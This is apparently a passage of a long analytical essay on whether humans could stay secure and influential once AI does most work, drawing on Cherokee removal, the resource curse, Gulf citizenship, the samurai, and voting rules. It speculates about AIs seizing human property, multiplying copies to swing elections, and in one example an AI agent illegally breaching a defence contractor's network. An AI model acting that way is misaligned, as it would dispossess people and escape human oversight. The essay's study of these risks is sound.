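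The removal of the Cherokee is harder for Assadi to explain. He says that President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would let them live on much less land and give up the rest. Assadi thinks this plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just, and was working with the Cherokee. President Andrew Jackson abandoned it, out of racism and because the government could not keep white settlers off Cherokee land. In Assadi's view this was a mistake that hurt the United States, since other nations learned not to trust it.

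Taking a minority's land can harm the majority too, as when the United States fought a long and expensive war in Florida to remove the Seminole. But Native nations in the West kept signing treaties with the United States until Congress ended the practice in 1871, so the loss of trust was far from complete. The people who gained from taking land also often escaped the harm that followed. Georgia gave away Cherokee land to white residents by lottery, while soldiers, taxpayers and settlers elsewhere bore the burden of later wars.

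The Cherokee had also done much of what Assadi recommends to avoid such a fate. They farmed and traded, had treaties with the federal government, and in 1827 adopted a written constitution. In 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Federal troops drove them out anyway in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died. Their land was valuable, and their neighbours saw them as a separate race. The government that should have enforced the ruling sided with the people taking the land, while white Georgians' own property stayed secure.

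Filan also worries, based on this case, that a single seizure could lead to others. If 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5% chance of trying to rob humans, there would be a 63% chance that at least one tried. Assadi accepts that seizures could spread this way, but hopes that AIs would police one another, as the federal government should have policed the settlers.

Assadi considers Tasmania the closest case to a rational total seizure. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and British colonists arrived in 1803. Assadi says the Tasmanians had lost most of their technology and had no authorities the British could negotiate with. He concludes that AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful, separate AI society suddenly meets human society, and much less likely to if the two develop under the same property law.

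Part of that account is wrong. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, negotiated with the surviving groups and persuaded most of them to leave for Flinders Island, where many soon died. The governor, George Arthur, later called it a fatal error that the colony had not made a treaty at the start. The Tasmanians also did not die out completely, since thousands of people today trace their descent from them. The colonists could have bargained, but they wanted the land for sheep and had little use for the people living on it. They took nearly all of it and went on buying and selling it among themselves under English property law.

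## Do states look after people they do not need?

Duvenaud thinks that once AI does the work, governments will have as little use for most of their citizens as the colonists in Tasmania had for the people already living there. He told 80,000 Hours that ordinary people have never had much direct control over the state, so their main protection has been that the state needed them.

A government may need its people's work and taxes, or it may only need them not to revolt. An oil-rich ruler, for example, can do without his subjects' taxes but still fear an uprising. Advanced AI could end both needs, but past governments have often lost only one, so history can give some idea of which matters more.

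### The vote as a concession

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled Europe's parliaments gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so to prevent revolution. The rich could have handed out money whenever revolt was likely, but the poor would have expected the money to stop once the danger passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it let the poor set the taxes.

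Suppose redistribution is worth $10 a year to a poor person, who values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Receiving it every year, as she would in a democracy, is worth $100. A revolution is worth only $60 to her, because the fighting destroys much of what the poor would seize. If the rich pay only in years when a revolt is possible, and each future year has a chance *q* of being one, then the most they can offer her in a dangerous year is worth:

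$10 + $90 × *q*

| Chance that revolt is possible in a given year | Value of the payments | What the rich do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $82 | Pay, and keep power |
| 10% | $19 | Grant the vote, since $19 will not prevent a $60 revolution |
| 0% | $0 | Pay nothing, and keep power |

In this model, frequent threats of revolution make elites less likely to extend the vote, because the poor can count on being paid off repeatedly. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while landowners and officials kept control. Britain's workers were less organised and got the vote sooner.

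AI police might produce the situation in the last row. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away, so it does not predict that people in today's democracies would lose it if the threat of revolt disappeared. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but think it is hard to exclude people once they have parties and voting rights. Whether it would still be hard with AI soldiers is a separate question.

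The British evidence fits the theory well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots also preceded the reform of 1867. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found strong support for it. They measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. This is a good measure because a country's own suffrage laws are unlikely to have caused those events.

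Fear of revolt was not the only reason states extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class probably helped too, especially in winning votes for women. Few governments expected women to overthrow them, so this gives some hope that a group without force can still win rights. But women also did a great deal of work that no state could have done without.

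### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs.

A leader who has $1 billion to spend and needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 10 million supporters, he can give each only $100, and will probably do better to spend the money on hospitals, courts and roads that everyone can use. By this reasoning, democracies provide more public services because their leaders need the support of too many people to buy it with individual payments.

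Small coalitions also tend to be loyal. A general who helps a rival take power has no guarantee of a place in the new government. If the coalition is a thousand people drawn from a selectorate of a million, he has good reason to stay with the current leader, who can then keep more money for himself.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, add the threat of revolution. A leader who fears one can improve public services, or he can restrict the things people need to organise, such as a free press and the right to assemble. Restrictions also damage the economy, because merchants and engineers need to communicate too. A leader who depends on taxes will therefore hesitate to impose them, but one who depends on oil or foreign aid loses little by doing so. Leaders with small coalitions and this kind of income are the most secure.

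Income from AI could affect states the way oil income does. Duvenaud says in Wilbin's highlights of their interview that a state can tolerate protest while most people have jobs to go to, but might collapse if 30% or 40% of people had all day to block roads. He expects governments to respond by restricting freedom, which they could do if they no longer needed people to move around and work.

Selectorate theory gives more reason for hope about democracies than Duvenaud does. It implies that leaders will serve unemployed people as long as those people's votes decide who governs. For example, pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Humans would be in danger if leaders could stay in office without human votes, or if AIs could vote and outnumbered humans.

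### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who holds power. States that live on oil or minerals often neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect, since it will not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers an oil state still employs.

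A good answer to the claim that some jobs will always need a human is that somebody has to pay for them. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, for example. Governments now get back some of what they spend on education when pupils grow up and pay tax, but if those pupils will never earn anything, the financial case for funding schools disappears.

*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The closer the share of a government's revenue from AI companies gets to those oil shares, the less the government depends on taxing wages.

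This is a useful warning sign, but Norway is the best evidence against any simple version of the argument that states neglect people they do not need. Its state oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the best educated and healthiest in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials before it found oil, which few countries can match. But many of the countries likely to grow rich from AI are also established democracies, and in that respect they are more like Norway than like a dictatorship that finds oil.

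Building on Acemoglu and Robinson, Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that European elites shared wealth and power partly because strikes and riots could stop production, a threat that owners of AI and robots would not face. These owners would have no incentive to support a basic income, and might undo public education and health care. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

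He compares it unfavourably with feudalism. A medieval lord lived off his peasants, but he needed them and owed them protection. A rich family with robots could grow its own food, build its own houses and have almost nothing to do with anyone else. If such a family owned a car factory today, the state would tax the company's profits, the workers' wages and the goods the family buys. If the factory instead made robots that worked only for the family, there would be no wages or sales to tax.

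A government could still tax the family's land and machines, which are hard to hide. Whether it did would depend on who controlled the government, and Carvalho worries that AI surveillance would make dissent easier to suppress. He cites research showing that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the systems helped to quell it.

### Does oil hinder democracy?

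The best-known attempt to measure oil's effect on democracy is the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil states can tax less and spend more, they can pay for more repression, and their people are slower to move into work and education that tend to produce demands for democracy.

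Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it exported oil, and might not be one now if it had never found any. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Most of their estimates were either too close to zero to count as an effect or suggested that resources slightly helped democracy.

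Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data and argued that the long time span hides a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments nationalised the industry and kept the money. From about 1980, oil does seem to have helped dictatorships avoid becoming democracies.

This is the most convincing of the three accounts, because a ruler could hardly stop depending on taxpayers while a foreign company kept most of the oil profit. Its weakness is that Andersen and Ross chose the dividing line after much of the history was known. A 2014 review by Anar Ahmadov, which pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies, also found that oil is associated with less democracy, though the size of the association varies by region.

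Haber and Menaldo asked what happens to a country when its source of income changes, which is the question that matters more for AI. Andersen and Ross's reply is mainly about dictatorships that stay dictatorships. There is much less evidence that oil destroys existing democracies. Venezuela may be one case, but Norway, Canada and Britain all found large amounts of oil and kept holding elections.

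### Why Oman built schools

Undemocratic states differ widely in how well their people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned an average of about $8,000 per person a year from oil and gas between 1995 and 2014, and for decades each had a single autocratic ruler. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

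Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that some oil-rich states are generous to their people because their rulers fear revolt. Oman's Sultan Said had oil money from the mid-1960s but spent very little of it on his people. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it educated the people. By 1970 Marxist rebels were winning in the south and others had begun attacks further north, so his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help. Qaboos began building schools and clinics within days, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

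Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on oil states around the world. Where a movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in similar oil states without such a threat. Separatist rebellions had no consistent effect, perhaps because better schools do not satisfy people who want their own country. Threats to governments without oil, which had less money to offer, had no consistent effect either. Left-wing movements seem to account for the result, and there is too little data on other kinds of movement to say much about them.

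These findings count against Duvenaud's claim if it means that governments help only people whose work they need, since Qaboos could sell oil whether or not his subjects could read. The findings fit the claim well if the people a government needs include those it would be dangerous to ignore.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear could protect people for long, since a ruler could stop paying once he felt safe. Oman's rebels were beaten by 1976, yet the government has provided good services ever since, which Eibl and Hertog attribute partly to the political danger of withdrawing benefits. But Omanis could still cause trouble. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs. A ruler with AI police might feel able to ignore such protests, and Oman's history does not show whether he would keep the hospitals open anyway.

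### Citizens of the Gulf

In some Gulf states, citizens are already a small minority who live well while others do most of the work. The United Arab Emirates last published a count by nationality for 2010, when 948,000 of its 8.26 million residents (11.5%) were citizens. Its population has since passed 10 million. Kuwait's civil registry counted 4.86 million residents at the end of 2023, of whom 1.55 million (32%) were Kuwaiti. Qatar does not publish the number of its citizens, but outside estimates put them at about a tenth of residents.

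Citizens of these states pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care. About four in five working Kuwaitis have a government job, often an undemanding one. If migrant workers stand for AIs and citizens for humans, the citizens' situation looks like Hanson's comfortable retirement, and it has lasted for two generations.

Gulf citizens hold the political power that humans might lack. The ruling families, their ministers and most senior officers are citizens. Migrants cannot vote, usually need an employer's sponsorship to stay, and can be deported if they strike. The Gulf therefore shows that a minority can live on other people's work while it controls the state. Humans would be in the same position only if they could switch off or expel the AIs that fed them.

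Most Gulf citizens do not govern either, and their benefits depend on the rulers continuing to recognise them as citizens. Kuwait has about 100,000 stateless residents, known as the bidoon, many of them from families that failed to register as citizens around independence. They once supplied much of the army's rank and file. From the mid-1980s the government began to cut their access to free schools and health care, and after the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91 it dismissed most of those in the army and police. Since 2024 the emir has suspended parliament, and Kuwait has also taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage.

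Bahrain's rulers rely partly on foreign security forces. They have long recruited police from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan, and in 2011 Saudi and Emirati forces came to support them against a mass protest movement, which the government crushed. A ruler who can bring in guards from abroad has less reason to fear the people at home, and a ruler with AI guards would not need to recruit abroad.

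### The samurai and the princes

Two privileged classes lost their purpose while a state was still paying them. The samurai had been Japan's soldiers and administrators, and with their families they made up around 6% of the population. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the new government recruited an army of commoners. Carvalho mentions the samurai as a warning, because expert swordsmen were no match for peasants with modern rifles.

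The samurai's hereditary stipends still took up roughly a third of government revenue. In 1876 the government made them exchange the stipends for bonds. The smallest stipends became bonds worth 14 years' income at 7% interest, which paid 98% of the old stipend each year (14 × 7%). The largest became bonds worth five years' income at 5%, which paid 25%.

The terms favoured the poorest, but their stipends had been small and the government had already cut them. Most bondholders received about 30 yen a year in interest, less than half of what a Tokyo labourer earned. Prices then rose sharply, and rice roughly doubled in price between 1877 and 1880. Many samurai sold their bonds or lost the money in businesses they did not know how to run. Former lords, whose bonds were far larger, became bankers and investors.

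Some samurai revolted. In the biggest uprising, in 1877, tens of thousands fought under Saigō Takamori, and the conscript army defeated them within eight months. The samurai who did best found new work. Samurai could read and had experience of government, so many became officials, teachers, policemen and army officers. The men who abolished the stipends were mostly samurai themselves and had an interest in finding jobs for others like them.

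India's princes had better legal protection. Britain had relied on them as allies since the rebellion of 1857, but independent India needed them only to give up their states peacefully. In return, it promised them tax-free annual payments, known as privy purses, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed. By 1970 the payments went to about 280 former rulers and cost less than 50 million rupees a year, a trivial part of the national budget.

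India stopped paying privy purses to its former princes even though the payments cost it little. Several princes had backed opposition parties in the 1967 election, and Indira Gandhi's government wanted to show that it was on the side of the poor. In 1970, a constitutional amendment to abolish the purses fell a fraction of a vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled that he could not. Gandhi won a large majority the next year, and parliament abolished the payments by constitutional amendment in December 1971.

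Few of the princes were ruined. They kept much of their private property, though taxes and limits on landholding reduced it, and several turned their palaces into hotels. Others won seats in parliament, helped by their famous names. After the state stopped their special payments, they still had the same vote and the same courts as any other Indian, and the state still depended on hundreds of millions of people much like them.

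Humans without work would lack the samurai's main escape, which was to become useful in some other way. If they also lost control of the state, they would have less protection than the princes did. But the subjects of these governments had not been able to design them. An AI ruler might have no fellow feeling for humans, or its makers might have trained it to care about people who could do nothing for it. The history of sultans, reformers and prime ministers is a poor guide to which of these would happen.

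Duvenaud is less certain than his best-known line suggests. He says in the interview that humans might keep a small income forever because they would be very cheap to support, and that he has no decisive argument against this. He expects most people to be comfortable in the early years. He sees danger later, when the economy has doubled enough times for land or energy to run short, and an acre that supports one family could instead run millions of digital minds.

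## Would competition punish a society that spends on humans?

A government might willingly leave that acre to the family, then lose it to a neighbouring state that had filled every acre with computers. Even a peaceful society that was kind to its humans would have to keep up with rivals that spent nothing on theirs.

### How rivalry affects the treatment of citizens

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues examined this pressure in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a longer version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the article argues that competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing.

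Schaeffer's notes give the steps of that talk's argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. Competition therefore selects among institutions, but not for welfare. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that hold welfare down, those institutions can spread, even if the technology looks harmless. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the argument is "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". The early steps are close to platitudes, but the conclusion isn't. It holds only where competition is intense enough, and the argument alone can't establish how intense that must be.

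Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains the spread of farming in much the same way. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, but over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

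In Russia the same pressure worked in both directions. In the seventeenth century its cavalrymen lived off land that the state granted them, and they needed peasants to work it. The law code of 1649 let landlords reclaim runaway peasants however long ago they had fled, which completed the peasants' enserfment. Two centuries later Russia lost the Crimean War. In 1856 Dmitry Milyutin, a general who later became war minister, called for a large trained reserve. But a serf became free when he joined the army, so the state could not train serfs for a few years and send them back to their masters. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861. Historians disagree about how much the army had to do with either decision. The cavalry was already going out of date in 1649, so its political influence may have mattered more than its military value.

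Rivalry has sometimes helped citizens more directly. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation*, a 2016 conference paper, looks at states under military pressure after 1945, when conquest had become less acceptable. It finds that democracies with strong allies cut taxes at first and shifted spending towards social programmes, then raised taxes in the long run. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes at once and took as much as they could. The democracies seem to have been trying to get their citizens to agree to pay more later, a good reason for spending that applies only to people who pay taxes.

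### What kindness costs in growth

While people still work, money spent on their schools and hospitals may make a society stronger. Suppose that is no longer true, and that two societies of equal size would each grow 20% a year if they reinvested everything. One diverts a share *d* of its investment to humans. After *t* years:

its size compared with its rival = ((1 + 0.20 × (1 − *d*)) ÷ 1.20)^*t*

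| Spending on humans | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of investment every year | 1.7% smaller | 8% smaller | 15% smaller |
| 5% of investment every year | 8% smaller | 34% smaller | 57% smaller |
| 10% of investment every year | 15% smaller | 57% smaller | 81% smaller |
| A fixed sum, equal to 5% of investment in the first year | 4% smaller | 5% smaller | 5% smaller |

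Giving humans a fixed share costs the society more and more because it loses the growth on everything it has already given away. With a fixed sum, the payment takes less than 0.1% of what the society could invest after 25 years, and the gap with its rival stops widening. If the payment rose by 2% a year, humans would receive about seven times as much after a century, and the society would still be less than 6% smaller than its rival.

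A society could support humans with only a small competitive disadvantage if they were content to grow richer more slowly than everyone else and let their share of the economy shrink. But if land or energy prices rose as fast as the economy, keeping people housed and fed would take a constant share.

The timing is also a problem, because with a fixed sum, more than four-fifths of the gap opens in the first ten years. Those could be the years when states are racing hardest to build AI and a government is most tempted to tell its citizens to wait.

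### Two states or twenty

At the same workshop, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied to MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when successful ones are copied or multiply. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that he concluded that under some conditions, such as when only two states compete, some equilibria preserve citizens' welfare.

Suppose two states each divert 10% of their investment to their citizens, so both grow 18% a year instead of 20%, and each will cut that spending if the other does. A state that cuts first grows 20% for a year before its rival follows. It keeps a lead of about 1.7%, but the lead doesn't grow. Its citizens would lose their support in exchange for this small lead, so a government that cared about them at all would probably not cut first. A state that cut anyway would not gain enough to drive the other out.

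Matching is much harder with more states, because two states have only one relationship to watch and twenty have 190. A state that cuts welfare to keep up with one harsh neighbour also looks harsh to the other eighteen, and they may start cutting too. Each state would also prefer that another resist the harsh one. And a state that gets slightly ahead can conquer its weakest neighbour, then attack the next with the resources of both.

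Something like this happened in ancient China. From 356 BC the minister Shang Yang reorganised the state of Qin for war. He made households answer for one another's crimes and pushed people into farming and fighting, though he also let commoners earn rank and land by killing enemies. Qin's six main rivals allied against it several times, but the alliances kept breaking up, partly because Qin offered members separate deals. Qin had conquered all six by 221 BC, but its dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, so a state that defeats its rivals is not necessarily stable at home.

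More recent evidence suggests that the number and balance of rivals also matter. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) found that over the past 200 years states adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a theoretical model of AI companies in which a high degree of competition can make the race to AGI riskier. Neither finding is about how states treat their citizens, and much of the technology that states adopted under pressure made people better off.

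Patell also concludes only that a good equilibrium can exist. In the matching example, both states could instead settle into giving their citizens nothing, because neither would gain by being the only one to start giving. Two states that began this way might stay that way.

### Carlsmith's locusts

States that learn to restrain one another might still lose to a rival with no interest in restraint. In the workshop's first keynote, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts". *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes locusts as those who want to use all resources to replicate as fast as possible.

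Carlsmith is sure that human workers will be uncompetitive in the long run, but he thinks human values might still compete. AIs could work for human ends, just as a security guard whom parents hire to protect their children serves the parents' values. Building an AI that pursues good ends may cost more than building one that pursues something easy to measure, such as clicks, but researchers might eventually eliminate the difference.

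Competition can also make everyone worse off, as in an arms race where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this problem because every party wants a way out. They may be unable to trust one another, but better technology could help.

He is more worried that some values may give a society a competitive advantage. Many people instead make the strategy-stealing assumption, that a society with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain power and then use the power differently. On this assumption, a society that wanted people to flourish could mine, trade and arm itself exactly as one that wanted paperclips would, and the two would differ only in what they finally made.

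The assumption can fail in many ways. A good society may refuse to lie or exploit anyone, and it may pause to consider whether it is making a mistake. It may also have to protect frail human bodies, which a rival without humans can ignore. This last difficulty matters most for a human minority. A society cannot reinvest everything for a century, as a rival might, and only then help people, because those people need to eat in the meantime.

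Locusts are the extreme case, since they want growth for its own sake. They might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would consider that a waste and gladly sign an agreement against it. Locusts would have no reason to sign, because they want to burn resources.

When an audience member pressed him, Carlsmith accepted that he had chosen the worst possible opponent, and that real competition might never produce one. But locusts could develop gradually. An AI that values power for its own sake slightly more than its competitors do may gain a slight advantage, and repeated selection could push in that direction for a long time. Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be, since they would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that clever is conscious. That might comfort someone who cares about minds in general,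 but it wouldn't protect humans who are in the way.

His main remedy is to prevent such beings from being created, or at least from growing strong. This could mean limits on reproduction, weapons, technology or the settlement of space. To enforce these limits, somebody would need to watch for forbidden designs everywhere and be strong enough to stop them, and the same power could also support a tyranny or end all experiment. Carlsmith compares this kind of prevention to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control.

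The enforcers would almost certainly be AIs, since humans would be too slow to police AIs themselves. A human minority would then escape the locusts by accepting a guardian it might be unable to remove, and if the guardian's rules were permanent, the result would be lock-in.

### Can competition produce kindness?

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, gave a more hopeful account of competition at the next workshop, in December 2025. He argued that competition produced human values. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and loyalty. Anger at cheats helped too, because it made cheating less worthwhile. Later, societies turned these drives into ideas such as honour, charity and justice, which let larger groups work together.

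Competition also doesn't have to make everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients in water that varies little over long distances, yet there are a great many species. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success. Millidge expects something similar among AIs if there are many of them and none can take over.

He lists conditions for cooperative values to develop. The parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from dealing with one another, and good communication. They have to remember who cheated them, and there must be some cheating to guard against. Calculating the best move every time must also take too much effort, so that they rely on general rules such as "do not steal". AIs might fail to meet several of these conditions. They could merge instead of cooperating, read one another's minds so well that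 they no longer needed trust, or work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them.

Humans would not meet the condition of roughly equal power, even if the AIs met it among themselves. Competition might lead AIs to develop loyalty, fairness and even something like love, but only toward other AIs. Humans evolved all of these traits and still keep pigs in crates. Millidge's argument is therefore better evidence that competing AIs would have values people could recognise than that people would benefit from those values.

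Millidge also doubts that a break from competition improves values. He thinks creatures with resources to spare tend to drift into strange behaviour. Recent human history is some evidence against this, since rich countries do far more for disabled and elderly people than poor ones can. But Assadi warns that today's surplus may be temporary. If growth reaches its physical limits and populations keep rising, people could end up living near subsistence again, with little left over to help others.

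*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes a position between Carlsmith's and Millidge's. It credits peaceful competition with much of human progress, because firms have had to cut costs and scientists have had to produce true or useful ideas. It also considers how this trend might reverse once economies and governments no longer needed people, when firms could compete just as hard to please AIs.

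### When the pressure is weak

A smaller society is in danger only if its rival can use its lead to conquer it. A military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. If that applied to whole societies, one that diverted 10% of its investment to humans would be safe for about 65 years in the growth example. One that diverted 1% would be safe for about 660 years, much longer than any economy could keep growing at 20%. If a society paid a fixed sum instead, its rival would never gain a threefold lead.

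Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A small society with a good deterrent can evidently survive beside a much richer one. But North Korea treats its people terribly, so a strong defence allows a government to treat its people well without ensuring that it will.

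Nobody knows whether future weapons will favour defence. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an roughly 80% chance that they will in space, because an attacker must send its forces a very long way, using a lot of resources. Distance would help defenders much less on Earth. Another reply to the talk was that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack.

Rivals could also agree to limit the competition. Assadi's example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which in the 1970s stopped its members from fighting over the best spots. Licensed fishers drew lots for numbered locations and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. They could enforce the system without any outside authority because each fisher knew where the others should be, and anyone with a good spot that day had good reason to chase off an intruder. States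 also managed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Promises about military power are harder to enforce, since no court can compel states to keep them and the first to cheat might win outright.

A world government would remove the rivals, but it would also leave people with no other state to flee to. Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their future without at least one of three things: a world government, strong agreements between states, or a strong advantage for defence. He gives no odds, but if each had a 50% chance of existing when the others did not, the chance of having none would be 12.5%.

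A treaty that protected humans might not need to restrain growth very precisely. If every state had to divert 10% of its investment to its people, they would all grow at 18% and none would fall behind. Inspectors would have to catch cheats within a few years, because a state that secretly stopped paying would be 18% ahead after a decade. Where defence was easy, that lead would probably not be enough to win a war.

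## Can a small human minority keep a vote or a veto?

If most voters were AIs, a state that had promised a tenth of its investment to its people could break that promise after the next election. People might try to prevent this by writing guarantees into the constitution while they still have the power. Those guarantees would have to hold even when voters can copy themselves and nearly all the judges, police and soldiers are AIs.

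### Buying an election with copies

Suppose 100 million people vote, and one party is losing by 45 million votes to 55 million. If every AI can vote too, the party needs just over 10 million copies of a mind that supports it. By Shiller's lower estimate, each mind needs 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ could run about 700 of them, and 14,000 chips would be enough. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them for election day would cost about $1 million. If each mind needed as much computing as a human brain, the party would need ten million chips, which would cost about $720 million to rent. Even that is far less than the roughly $16 billion that campaigns and their backers spent on the 2024 federal elections in the United States.

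The other party could do the same. If each made a billion copies, their votes would cancel out and humans would still decide the result. But a party that made 2% more copies than its rival would gain 20 million votes, twice the human lead, so the party that could afford the most computers would tend to win.

Shulman and Bostrom think humans would change their constitutions if they could clone themselves this easily. They suggest, for example, requiring anyone who creates a copy to share their voting power with it, so that making ten million copies would not add any votes.

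Under that rule, nobody could gain votes by splitting in two, just as nobody could gain money that way. This matters because AIs are very hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. The copies work with models from other companies, and one of the AIs involved illegally connects the house to a defence contractor's network. The eighteen Claudes might be one actor or eighteen, or some of them might form a single actor with another company's model.

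Arbel and colleagues want the law to group AIs by their goals when deciding what to punish, because punishing an AI deters only those that care what happens to it. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company owned by humans and run by AIs that can hold property and be sued. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that wanted the same things, since others might waste the company's money. Over time, each surviving company should behave like a single agent.

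This proposal is about liability and probably would not work for elections. If every company had a vote, a company could gain votes by splitting itself up, even though splitting gains it no money. Giving one vote to each distinct set of goals would fail too, because a party could make its copies' goals distinct by giving each copy a different hobby. It would also be odd for AIs to lose votes because they agree with one another, when two people who agree about everything still have a vote each. If copies had to share a vote, officials would need to decide only which minds came from which, not how many minds there were.

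The rule doesn't settle who gets a vote. If AIs could vote only with shares of existing human votes, they would start with none, while every human baby would receive a new vote on growing up. Shulman and Bostrom think different rules can be fair when they reflect different abilities to reproduce. They argue that human societies would also limit births if people could produce a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine.

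### Limits on copying

A state could also restrict copying directly, by setting quotas or requiring a deposit large enough to support each new mind. Bostrom and Shulman add that illegal copies might have less political power than similar minds created legally, which would remove much of the reason to make illegal copies.

Enforcing any of this would require inspectors to look inside privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that has full access, reports any crimes and then erases its memory of everything else. Such inspectors might well do the job even without any loyalty to humans, because unlicensed copies dilute the votes of existing AIs as much as those of humans, so AIs would have their own reasons to support the limit.

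But AIs might also agree to raise the quota, and even if they kept it, it would only preserve the balance of votes at the time it began. If humans were already 1% of voters, they would need further protection.

### Extra votes

The obvious protection is to give each human more votes than each AI. Companies have long experience with such an arrangement, which they call dual-class shares. Founders often keep shares with ten votes each and sell the public shares with one, so that a founder with just over 9.1% of the shares has a majority of the votes. The same multiple would not protect humans for long:

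| Human share of voters | Human share of votes, at ten votes each | Votes each human would need for half the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9 |
| 1% | 9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 999 |

Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special class of share. According to the company's October 2026 filing, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so selling more shares to the public does not reduce its voting power. Anthropic also has a trust whose trustees can elect a majority of the company's board but have no financial stake in the company.

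A constitution could give humans as a group a fixed share of the vote, such as 50.1% or a third, however many AIs there were. This human bloc could last as long as people had children, though the state would have to decide whether emulated human brains counted as members.

Shareholders who own a small part of a company can keep control of it even when its directors try to take that control away. In 2018 the Redstone family's company held about 10% of the shares in the American broadcaster CBS and about 80% of the votes. CBS's directors tried to issue new voting shares to all shareholders, which would have cut the family's share of the votes to about 17%. The two sides went to court in Delaware, and the directors dropped the plan in a settlement four months later.

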